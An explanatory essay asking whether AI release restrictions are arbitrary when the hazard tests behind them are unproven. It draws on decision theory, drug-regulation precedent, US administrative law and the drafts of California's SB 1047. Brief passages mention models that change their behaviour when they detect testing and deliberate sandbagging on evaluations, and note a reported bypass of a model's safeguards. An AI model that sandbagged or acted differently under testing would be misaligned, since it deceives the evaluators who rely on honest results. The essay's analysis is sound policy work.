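# Are AI release restrictions arbitrary when the tests behind them have not been shown to predict harm?

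## How tests that stand in for harm come to decide AI releases

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release. Some of the tests concern how much a model could help someone planning serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Evaluators give the model questions or simulated tasks that resemble part of the harmful act, without carrying out the act itself. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether, when and on what terms the public gets the model. A *release restriction* is any rule or decision that delays, limits, sets conditions on, blocks or reverses the release of a model. Critics call many of these restrictions arbitrary because nobody has shown that the tests behind them predict harm.

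### From a feared event to a release decision

Take one feared event: a person with little laboratory training makes a dangerous pathogen with an AI model's help and releases it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, break such an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. The attacker has to get through all of them, so the chance of success is a product:

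P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

Each p is the chance of completing one stage, given success in the stages before it. AI help raises some of these chances more than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model raises the chance of sound planning from 0.3 to 0.9 while the chance of formulating the agent stays at 0.01. The overall chance triples but is still below one in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues add that a product that allows only one route per stage comes out too low, because an attacker can acquire materials or deliver an agent by several routes.

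Evaluators test only part of the chain. Anterola and colleagues find that existing tests mostly measure planning and parts of enhancement, while formulation and delivery have no agreed AI tests. One of the most common tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its questions describe virology experiments that have run into trouble, and the model has to diagnose the problem. Its designers tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. They also left out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so even a model with a perfect score has demonstrated only related skills.

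*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the test's original study answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. A developer then has to compare results like these with a threshold it has set. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its thresholds in a voluntary policy. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes one for systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, after ten biological evaluations of its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out that kind of help, and it released the model with stricter safeguards. Ho and Berg (2025) examined the decision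 a few weeks later in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

The virology test is a *hazard proxy*, a test whose result people take as a sign that a model could contribute to serious harm. Anthropic's line is a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires safeguards or limits release. Developers usually use hazard proxies to judge whether a model has reached it. Some regulators use a cruder stand-in, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) presents this figure alongside developers' capability thresholds. Anyone with the training records can check how much computation a model's training took, but that amount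 is a less direct sign of potential harm than a virology test result.

### Uplift, marginal risk and open weights

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model's test score alone is not enough to determine its uplift, but researchers can measure uplift directly by giving the model to some participants, withholding it from others and comparing the results.

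How risky a release looks depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's threshold for biological help to novices uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. *Marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond that of models and tools already available, has a baseline that changes with each new release. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows that a downloadable coding model from Meta scored roughly on a par with human experts on the virology test and a companion test about human pathogens, and at or below the level of other open models. That result looks worrying when the model is compared with experts, but it looks like very little added risk when the model is compared with what anyone could already download.

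Code World Model is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, or weights, so its developer cannot undo the release. Anterola and colleagues account for this by including an exposure factor as a multiplier in their estimates of expected harm. The factor is 1 when the public can use a model over the internet on the developer's servers, and lower when the developer vets users. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety features. These values are the researchers' own working assumptions.

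### Low scores and high scores

Concluding from a low score that a danger is absent (*ruling out*) is safer than concluding from a high score that it is present (*ruling in*). A model that fails basic virology questions is unlikely to coach a beginner through a difficult experiment, but a model that answers them all correctly may still be little use in the lab. Ho and Berg conclude that, for biology benchmarks generally, poor results are a good sign that a model adds minimal risk, while good results are highly ambiguous.

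Anthropic (2026) described facing that ambiguity when it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but those results were also ambiguous.

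Evaluators can rule out a danger only if they have drawn out the model's full ability. According to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a motivated user with time, extra tools and specialised training data can probably get more from a model than a standard test run does. Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour, which the AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* lists among the new problems for safety testing. SecureBio judges that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is a far worse mistake than wrongly suspecting a harmless one.

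### What makes a test valid

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and traits, have long had names for the ways a test can fail to support the conclusions people draw from it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies those names to AI evaluation.

*Content validity* is how fully a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. A driving test held entirely in a car park covers parking but misses junctions, motorways and rain. Biology tests have the same gap when they cover planning and troubleshooting but leave out formulation and delivery. Running only part of a test also reduces its coverage. Beam's developers left out the 172 of the virology test's 279 questions that require images.

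*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Companies testing self-driving cars report how often the automated system disengaged. Even if the count is accurate, a low one may reflect easy roads more than safe driving. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the link between the count and safety is an assumption that somebody has to check. ProtocolQA, another common biology test, raises a similar doubt. Its makers altered or removed a step in published laboratory protocols and had models identify the correction. Ho and Berg question how closely these planted errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

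*Predictive validity* is how well a test score forecasts the later outcome it is meant to stand for. Checking it for a driving test is laborious but simple. Researchers would follow test-takers for five years and see whether those with better marks had fewer crashes.

No such check is possible for AI and mass-casualty weapons, because it would require models with a range of scores and a record of attacks carried out with and without their help. SecureBio's essay ranks real AI-enabled incidents as the strongest evidence, above theoretical arguments, tests and laboratory trials, but expresses the hope that the field never gets there. Even an incident might not settle the question, because investigators would have to show that the attacker would have failed without the model. The inquiries into the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo took years without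 having to establish that. Restrictions also make the record harder to interpret. If a developer withholds a high-scoring model and no attack follows, the score may have been a false alarm, or the restriction may have prevented an attack.

The same difficulty arises outside biology. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concerns AI systems escaping human control. Criterion validity, which includes predictive validity, is agreement with an outside standard. The paper drops it from its framework because the field has no established gold-standard measure to compare against.

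Researchers can observe outcomes short of harm, such as success at a laboratory task. SecureBio proposes to calibrate cheap tests against a small number of uplift studies, much as vaccine researchers use immune markers to estimate protection. But a large enough uplift study costs millions of dollars, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for building a benchmark, and developers may have released stronger models by the time the study is finished. Harm is easier to measure in cybersecurity, because attackers constantly break into networks and cause losses that researchers can count. Even so, Anterola and colleagues treat performance on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network as the best public proxy, and warn against reading it as a direct estimate of criminals' success.

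### Who restricts releases, and how

The mildest restriction keeps the model on the developer's servers and filters what people can do with it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this arrangement for Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen requests and answers. When a classifier detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, it blocks Fable 5 from responding and an older model handles the request. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch some requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. For chemical and biological weapons, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists classifiers, access controls and security controls among the protections the company has committed to maintain whatever its competitors do.

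Under staged access, a developer gives the model, or its most sensitive abilities, to selected users first. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. OpenAI took a related approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own framework, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company released the model broadly in September 2026 with stronger protections. It had planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a group of testers and then to defenders. The push for staging can also come from outside the company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had faced a request earlier in the year to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

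A developer can also withhold a model's weights and sell access instead. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that local copies may give users more privacy, lower costs and less dependence on a supplier, but that the developer loses the ability to monitor use or recall the model. A developer who publishes weights cannot rely on classifiers or staged access, because users can remove the classifiers and share the files. A threshold that would only make a hosted service refuse some requests can therefore stop an open-weight release altogether.

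Governments can go further and issue orders. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The proxy for harm was a demonstrated bypass, not a test score. Within two weeks the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Legislatures can also write conditions for release into law. California's lawmakers tried to do so in 2024 with SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

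### The critics' argument

Stripped to its premises and conclusion, the case against these restrictions runs as follows:

1. The hazard proxies lack evidence that they predict harm.
2. The thresholds built on them therefore encode evaluators' intuitions.
3. Because they rest on intuition, firms and officials can bend them to favour some companies over others.
4. Restrictions based on them are therefore unjustified.

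People who build the tests behind AI release restrictions largely accept the criticism that these tests have not been shown to predict harm. In an essay, SecureBio calls the link between test performance and potential for harm "poorly understood".

The next step in the argument is that if no data link one score to tolerable danger and a higher score to intolerable danger, someone has to pick the cut-off. Anterola and colleagues write that AI companies have produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". Anthropic acknowledged in its July 2026 policy that it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold.

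The worry about favouritism concerns *regulatory capture*, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. A large developer with its own evaluation staff could help write thresholds that suit its products and burden smaller rivals or publishers of open weights. Companies often rely on private tests, which makes this favouritism hard for outsiders to detect.

The conclusion covers measures as different as filtering one kind of question and recalling a whole model, and a company can object to one while using the other. Anthropic restricts its own models based on tests that stand in for harm, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it objected that the government's standard, if applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

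Someone can doubt the tests and still support restrictions. Ho and Berg found that existing biology tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the danger was plausible and the tests could not rule it out. Anterola and colleagues called the thresholds ad hoc, but they want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit.

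## Does a restriction need a test proven to predict harm? The logic of the argument

Ho and Berg thought that the biology tests were weak evidence but that Anthropic was still largely right to tighten its safeguards. Both can be true only if a restriction can be reasonable without a test proven to predict harm. Critics who call restrictions unjustified because the tests are unproven assume, usually without saying so, that only a proven test can justify one.

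### Four complaints under one word

Critics who call a restriction arbitrary may have any of four complaints in mind, and each needs different support.

Critics who call a restriction arbitrary may mean that the test score does not track harm. A developer that restricted models according to the number of letters in their names would be acting arbitrarily in this sense. To show that a restriction based on a virology test is arbitrary in the same way, a critic has to argue that the score has no link to harm, or that nobody can say anything useful about how strong the link is. It is not enough that nobody has shown the test to predict harm, because the link could still be strong, weak or absent.

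People who call a restriction arbitrary may mean that *the cut-off could just as well lie elsewhere*. This complaint depends on the premise that thresholds encode evaluators' intuitions, but not on any doubt about the test itself. Blood alcohol predicts crashes well, yet some countries set the drink-driving limit at 0.05% and others at 0.08%, and a legislature that wants a limit has to put it somewhere. The complaint becomes serious when the defensible cut-offs are so far apart that the choice among them determines, for most models, whether they are restricted.

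A third possibility is that *like cases get unlike treatment*. If two models get the same score and a government restricts only one of them, that is unfair even if the test predicts harm perfectly. The critic then needs the premise about favouritism, backed by a comparison of actual decisions, and must also show that the cases are alike. Two models with equal scores may differ in a way that matters, for example if one developer can withdraw its model and the other has published the weights.

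The complaint may instead be that *nobody gave reasons*. That complaint is about how the decision-maker acted, and it doesn't depend on any claim about tests. An official who bans a model without explanation acts arbitrarily even if the ban turns out to be a good idea.

Anterola and colleagues remark that companies set thresholds ad hoc. This is good evidence that the cut-offs could be different and that the reasons given for them are weak. But the critics' conclusion depends mostly on a separate complaint, that the scores are uninformative, and the remark is not evidence for that.

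### Weighing a restriction without proof

People often take precautions against events they can't predict well, and there is a standard way to work out when a precaution is worth its price. Restrict a model when

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability that releasing the model without the restriction leads to the feared harm, r is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent, and L is the size of the loss if the harm occurs. C is what is lost by restricting the model, including the useful work people would have done with it. The left-hand side is the loss the restriction prevents on average.

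The figures that follow are invented, to show how the rule behaves. Let the restriction cost $1 billion, let the catastrophe cost $1 trillion, and let the restriction prevent half of it. The two sides are equal when

p = C / (r × L) = 1 billion / (0.5 × 1 trillion) = 0.2%

Above that break-even probability the restriction is worth having, and below it the developer should release the model freely.

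Now suppose that before any testing the developer puts p at 0.1%. Restricting would cost $1 billion and avoid an expected loss of $500 million, so the developer plans to release. Then the model gets a high score on a hazard proxy. Suppose a dangerous model, meaning one whose release would lead to the harm, is three times as likely to get such a score as a harmless one. Statisticians call that factor the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 999 become 3 to 999, and p rises to about 0.3%. Restricting would now avoid an expected loss of about $1.5 billion, which is more than it costs, so the developer should restrict.

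If harmless models get high scores as often as dangerous ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, so p stays at 0.1% and the score is no reason to act differently.

By ordinary standards, the test with a ratio of 3 would look like a very poor predictor. Of every 1,000 models with the high score, about three would be dangerous and 997 harmless, so nearly every high score would be a false alarm. Restricting all 1,000 would still be worthwhile, because it would cost $1 trillion and avoid about $1.5 trillion in losses. The unstated step in the critics' argument is therefore false as a general rule. A test that predicts harm badly can justify a restriction if it shifts the probability enough and the loss is large enough compared with the cost.

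### What the critic and the defender have to show

This does not show that any real test has a likelihood ratio of 3. In the example, the ratio has to be at least about 2 to change the decision. A critic can rebut the argument by showing that the true ratio is close to 1, or that nobody can put useful bounds on it.

A critic could plausibly argue that the ratio moves towards 1 once nearly every new model passes a test, including models that nobody worries about, because a high score then no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Anthropic reported something close to this when it wrote that its models passed most of its quick tests. A critic could also argue that any ratio from 1 to 50 is defensible, so a developer can pick whichever value supports the decision it already prefers.

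The defender has to justify the claim that the ratio is high enough, as well as the other numbers, especially the starting estimate of p. If 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones would score highly on a test, a high score has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a low score has a ratio of one seventh. This test changes the decision only for people whose starting estimate is between about 0.07% and about 1.4%. People below that range would release the model whatever the result, because even a high score leaves p under the break-even point, and people above it would restrict the model whatever the result.

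The critics' point about intuition is strongest here. Experts could easily hold starting estimates further apart than 0.07% and 1.4%, and a test of this quality would not bring them to the same decision. A developer that would restrict a model at any score is relying on its starting estimate. It should say so, because citing the score would mislead people about what would change its decision.

The rule is more favorable to defenders on where the cut-off should lie. The cut-off should mark the lowest score at which p exceeds break-even, and small mistakes in placing it cost little. If the true p is 0.22% and the developer releases the model anyway, the expected net loss is $100 million, a tenth of what the restriction would have cost. But a cut-off that nobody has tried to connect to costs and probabilities may be off by a factor of a hundred.

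### Why quiet releases settle so little

For rare and very large harms, it takes far too long to check the tests by waiting to see what happens after models are released. The tests do start to look like false alarms if developers keep releasing high-scoring models and no catastrophe follows.

If every release has the same independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that n releases in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that remains reasonably plausible after such a run, statisticians set this expression equal to 5% and solve for p. The result, called the 95% upper bound, is roughly 3/n. After 30 releases without a catastrophe, the bound is 10%, which is 50 times the break-even probability in the example. Lowering it to the break-even probability of 0.2% would take 1,500 releases without a catastrophe, or 50 years at 30 releases a year.

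Almost everyone should also expect thirty quiet releases. The probability of that outcome is about 97% if p is 0.1% and about 94% if p is 0.2%. The quiet record therefore barely helps distinguish between the two figures (the likelihood ratio is about 1.03), so critics who dismiss the biology tests as uninformative can't rely much on this record either. It does count against an estimate as high as a one-in-ten chance of disaster per release.

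Real releases also break the assumptions. Newer models are more capable than older ones, so a past without catastrophes may understate the present risk. Harm from past releases may also not have appeared yet, since an attacker may need months or years to act. The likelihood ratio is even harder to measure. At a probability of 0.2% per release, researchers would expect only one catastrophe in about 500 releases, and they could not learn from one case how dangerous models usually score.

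### The objection that a large enough loss justifies anything

The rule's obvious weakness is that anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome could use it to justify any restriction, whatever the tests showed. If L is $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the break-even probability falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. If L is human extinction, valued at a thousand times more than that, the break-even probability falls to 0.00002%.

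Part of the reply is that a large possible loss is a reason to choose the measure that prevents the most harm for its cost, which often isn't the harshest one. With p = 0.3% and L = $1 trillion, as before, the expected loss is $3 billion. Suppose, again with invented figures, that filtering dangerous requests costs $50 million and prevents 40% of the harm, while withholding the model altogether costs $5 billion and prevents 50%. Filtering avoids an expected loss of $1.2 billion and withholding avoids $1.5 billion, so a developer that withheld the model instead of filtering would pay an extra $4.95 billion to avoid an extra $300 million. Justifying filtering is therefore not enough to justify withholding the model.

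Even when L is large, a restriction prevents little harm if r is small, as it is when attackers can get the same help from another model. Withholding a model can also make some other disaster more likely, because a model that helps an attacker may also help people who develop vaccines or repair software. In that case, C grows along with L.

These replies narrow the objection but do not fully answer it. In the comparison above, withholding becomes the better choice once L passes about $16.5 trillion, and some people think the losses at stake are far larger than that. But hazard proxies cannot help a defender who needs L to be enormous because p is one in a million, since no existing test can distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred million. That defense has to rely on general arguments about catastrophe, which a test score does not strengthen.

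### An unproven test cannot certify safety

Showing that test scores carry no information about harm would not by itself justify release, though critics sometimes write as if it would. A low score would be as uninformative as a high one, so developers could not cite it as reassurance. The decision would then depend on the starting estimate of p. In the example, someone who starts at 0.1% will release every model, and someone who starts at 0.5% will restrict every model.

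Low scores are informative when testing works well. On the test described earlier, 90% of dangerous models would score high, so a low score cuts p from 0.1% to about 0.014%. But if poor testing methods, or models that hold back, halve that share to 45%, a low score reduces p only to about 0.08%. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn of such deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*.

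Trials that measure uplift directly can mislead in the same direction. A trial with few participants will often find no statistically significant difference between people with and without the model because it is too small to detect one. Vaccaro and colleagues' review includes a trial of this kind from Anthropic, with eight people in each group. They recommend treating such a result as reassuring only if the researchers decided in advance how much uplift would matter and then ran an *equivalence test*. This test supports a claim of safety only if the data show that the true effect lies within limits set beforehand. They also recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a worrying effect, such as a fivefold improvement in performance.

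### Validating a test without causing the harm

If nobody can or should measure the final harm, the defender needs another reason to believe the ratio is well above 1. In one of the more concrete proposals, Vaccaro and colleagues would measure how similar a safe proxy task is to the dangerous task it stands for, then use that similarity to estimate whether results on the proxy carry over to the dangerous task.

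In their example, they describe each task by 18 numbers. These cover the thinking involved, the fields of knowledge it draws on, the resources it requires, and risk features such as how easily others could detect it and how far its effects could spread. A formula combines the two sets of numbers into a similarity score S, and a second formula turns S into a probability that the proxy is valid:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁S))

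The constant β₀ sets how likely validity is at zero similarity, and β₁ sets how quickly that likelihood rises with similarity. The worked example pairs a harmless task, designing a protocol to make a benign protein from mail-order materials, with planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. The similarity is 0.78 and the predicted validity is 0.88.

The 0.88 figure rests on values that Vaccaro and colleagues assumed for illustration (β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59), so it is not a finding about any existing test. They say that researchers would have to estimate both values from data. With the assumed values, even two tasks with a similarity of zero get a predicted validity of about 0.68. The standard for "valid" is also low, since it requires a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the real task, which would leave about 94% of the variation unexplained. The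 paper's main text suggests a tougher standard, equivalent to a correlation above 0.5.

In the example, the two tasks are close on most of the 18 features but furthest apart on the risk features, with the harmless task scoring 0.2 for potential scale and the dangerous one 0.8. Researchers can't remove this gap, because a proxy has to be less dangerous than its target for anyone to run it. They can, however, check whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on other safe tasks of varying similarity, then cautiously extend the pattern to the dangerous task. The results would either let a defender put bounds on the likelihood ratio or show that the critic is right that nobody can.

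### How drug regulators use unproven stand-ins

Medicine has for decades used *surrogate endpoints*, measures that stand in for the outcomes patients care about. Cancer patients want to live longer or feel better, but a trial that waits for deaths can take years, so researchers often measure whether tumours shrink. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* explains that US law recognises two grades of surrogate. A surrogate "known to predict" clinical benefit can support ordinary approval of a drug. One that is only "reasonably likely to predict" benefit can support accelerated approval, which is available for serious conditions.

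The weaker grade requires the company to run a confirmatory trial. Under its draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the FDA generally expects that trial to have started before it grants approval. If the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the agency can withdraw the approval. The FDA acknowledges that some patients will meanwhile take drugs that are never shown to have a clinical benefit.

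Accelerated approval of cancer drugs has had mixed results. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. By late 2024, the FDA had verified a clinical benefit for 57% of them, and 18% were off the market. Only 30% had evidence that patients lived longer, and three of the 90 accounted for 68% of the years of life gained. Follow-up can also be slow. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found a median of 3.8 years between accelerated approval and withdrawal. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting verification had passed their deadlines.

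So a careful regulator does act on surrogate measures it knows are unproven, which counts against the critics' unstated step. The comparison helps defenders less in other respects. A promising surrogate lets a drug onto the market early, whereas a worrying hazard proxy keeps a model off it, so errors harm different people. Drug companies can also run a confirmatory trial, because cancer deaths occur with or without a trial and researchers can compare patients who got the drug with those who didn't. Nobody can run an equivalent trial for biological attacks.

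Developers could still adopt the obligations that come with accelerated drug approval. For each restriction, they could name a study that would test its basis, such as a laboratory trial with novices, set a deadline for it, and state which results would lift the restriction. Even then, the study might not show whether the original test predicts harm. Naci and colleagues note that in more than half of accelerated approvals, companies used surrogate endpoints again in the trials that were supposed to confirm the benefit. Checking a virology quiz against a laboratory exercise has the same limitation, since the exercise is also a stand-in for real harm.

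### What American courts mean by arbitrary

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US courts can strike down a federal agency's action as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road-safety agency had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, but dropped the requirement in 1981. Carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with belts that drivers could permanently detach, and the agency said it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points.

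The Supreme Court accepted that an agency may act without direct evidence, since the available data often don't settle the matter. But the agency had to explain the evidence it did have and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", not just recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It also generally had to justify acting before looking for more evidence. The agency lost, in large part because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. Pierce (2026) summarises the fault as ignoring an alternative and relying on a factual finding inconsistent with the record. Four justices disagreed about the detachable belts and thought the agency's explanation was good enough, so judges can disagree about a particular case even when the standard is settled.

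The agency in *State Farm* cited uncertainty as a reason to remove a safety rule. A federal agency that lifted AI release restrictions because the tests are unproven, as some critics want, would also have to explain its decision.

Eighteen days earlier, the Supreme Court had decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. It admitted that this was uncertain because water might get in after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging. The justices unanimously upheld the assumption. They stressed that the commission was using it for a limited purpose and had disclosed the doubts. They also noted that other entries in the same table deliberately overstated releases, which helped offset any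 optimism. Finally, they said the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should be most reluctant to interfere.

An AI regulator could draw some support from that decision if it used a virology score to require extra safeguards and was open about the score's weaknesses. The decision would give less support to banning a model on the same score, because the score would no longer be serving a limited purpose. Nor does the decision justify caution in general, since the unproven assumption in that case made nuclear plants easier to approve.

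In *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), a media ownership case, the Supreme Court confirmed that the Administrative Procedure Act does not generally require agencies to conduct empirical or statistical studies. An agency's action has to be reasonable and reasonably explained. Under American administrative law, then, a decision can be arbitrary because the agency gave no reasons for it, but usually not just because it lacked a validation study. Meeting this legal standard is little evidence that a decision was wise. Judges defer to agencies largely because Congress gave the agencies the job, so a hazard proxy could survive in court even if its likelihood ratio were near 1.

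Many of those who restrict AI models don't have to meet the Administrative Procedure Act's standard for arbitrariness. The Act covers US government authorities, not private companies or state regulators. Congress and the courts are exempt. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Ninth Circuit Holds Agency Action Directed by Executive Order Arbitrary and Capricious* (2025), explains that the President is too. Courts disagree about how the standard applies to agencies that carry out a President's orders. In 2024 a federal appeals court on the west coast struck down a Labor Department minimum-wage rule because the department had considered no alternative to the figure the President had set. An appeals court in Washington, DC, had earlier excused a health agency from considering alternatives to a presidential directive.

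Legislatures have the most freedom. In a 1993 case about cable television, the Supreme Court held that when judges apply their most lenient test to a statute, the legislature's choice can rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A capability threshold in a statute could pass that test without a validation study or the explanation that an agency would have to give.

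## SB 1047 and later bills: what the objections said and which text they fit

California's legislature was free to act without a validation study, and did so in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest AI models. Opponents raised many of the objections that critics now make to release restrictions in general. But legislators rewrote the bill several times between February and August, and people on both sides often argued about wording that was no longer in it.

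### From "hazardous capability" to "reasonable care"

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February. The central test in this version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was whether a model had a *hazardous capability*, meaning that people could use it to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. The harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage, equally costly crimes committed by a model acting on its own, and threats of similar severity. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to bring it out.

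Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. It then certified its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make the determination could usually still train the model, but it had to guard against theft, be able to shut the model down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to name "specific tests and test results" that would be enough to exclude the danger.

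The February text therefore called for developers to rule out a danger, which is the best use of hazard proxies when the testing is thorough. It also treated a determination as unreasonable if the developer had ignored a weakness in its testing that another developer or the federal AI Safety Institute had already identified.

In the spring, legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. An intermediate draft from the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption and rewrote the bill around the risk of *critical harm*, which covered much the same list of harms (*SB 1047*, 2024). In August, legislators relaxed the standard again and dropped the perjury provision and the Frontier Model Division. Both houses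 passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) at the end of that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

| | February text | June committee text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations, or similar benchmark performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus versions of these models retrained with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Same, but the retraining must also cost more than $10 million |
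| Main standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or take on further duties | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, without the perjury clause |
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no Division |
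| Release despite unreasonable risk | Developer must "refrain" | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Under the final text, a developer had to assess before release whether its model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". It had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The bill set no pass mark, so a test result could block a release only if it led the developer or a court to conclude that the risk was unreasonable.

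Supporters disagreed about when the state could step in. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) said the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, thought a court could also order a careless developer to change course before then. The final text fits Mowshowitz's reading better, because it limits fines to cases of actual harm or imminent risk but lists court orders separately, without that limit.

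### What the compute line decided

The final bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Crossing that threshold did not block a model's release, but it gave the developer duties, including a duty to test. Release then depended on the risk revealed by testing and other evidence. Similarly, a tax office can audit every company above a certain turnover without treating turnover as evidence of fraud.

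The researcher Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). She wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (both quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

Developers can make a model more dangerous in several ways without crossing a compute threshold. They can have a finished model do more computation on each question, which can improve its answers without further training. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or retrain an existing model, typically for less than 1% of the original computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a threshold counted computation done after release, whether a model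 crossed it would depend partly on how people used the model. But extra computation has limits. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might not be able to make good use of most of it.

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to pick out models for closer attention. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), describe them as one tool among many and want capability thresholds to supplement them. Compute's advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test.

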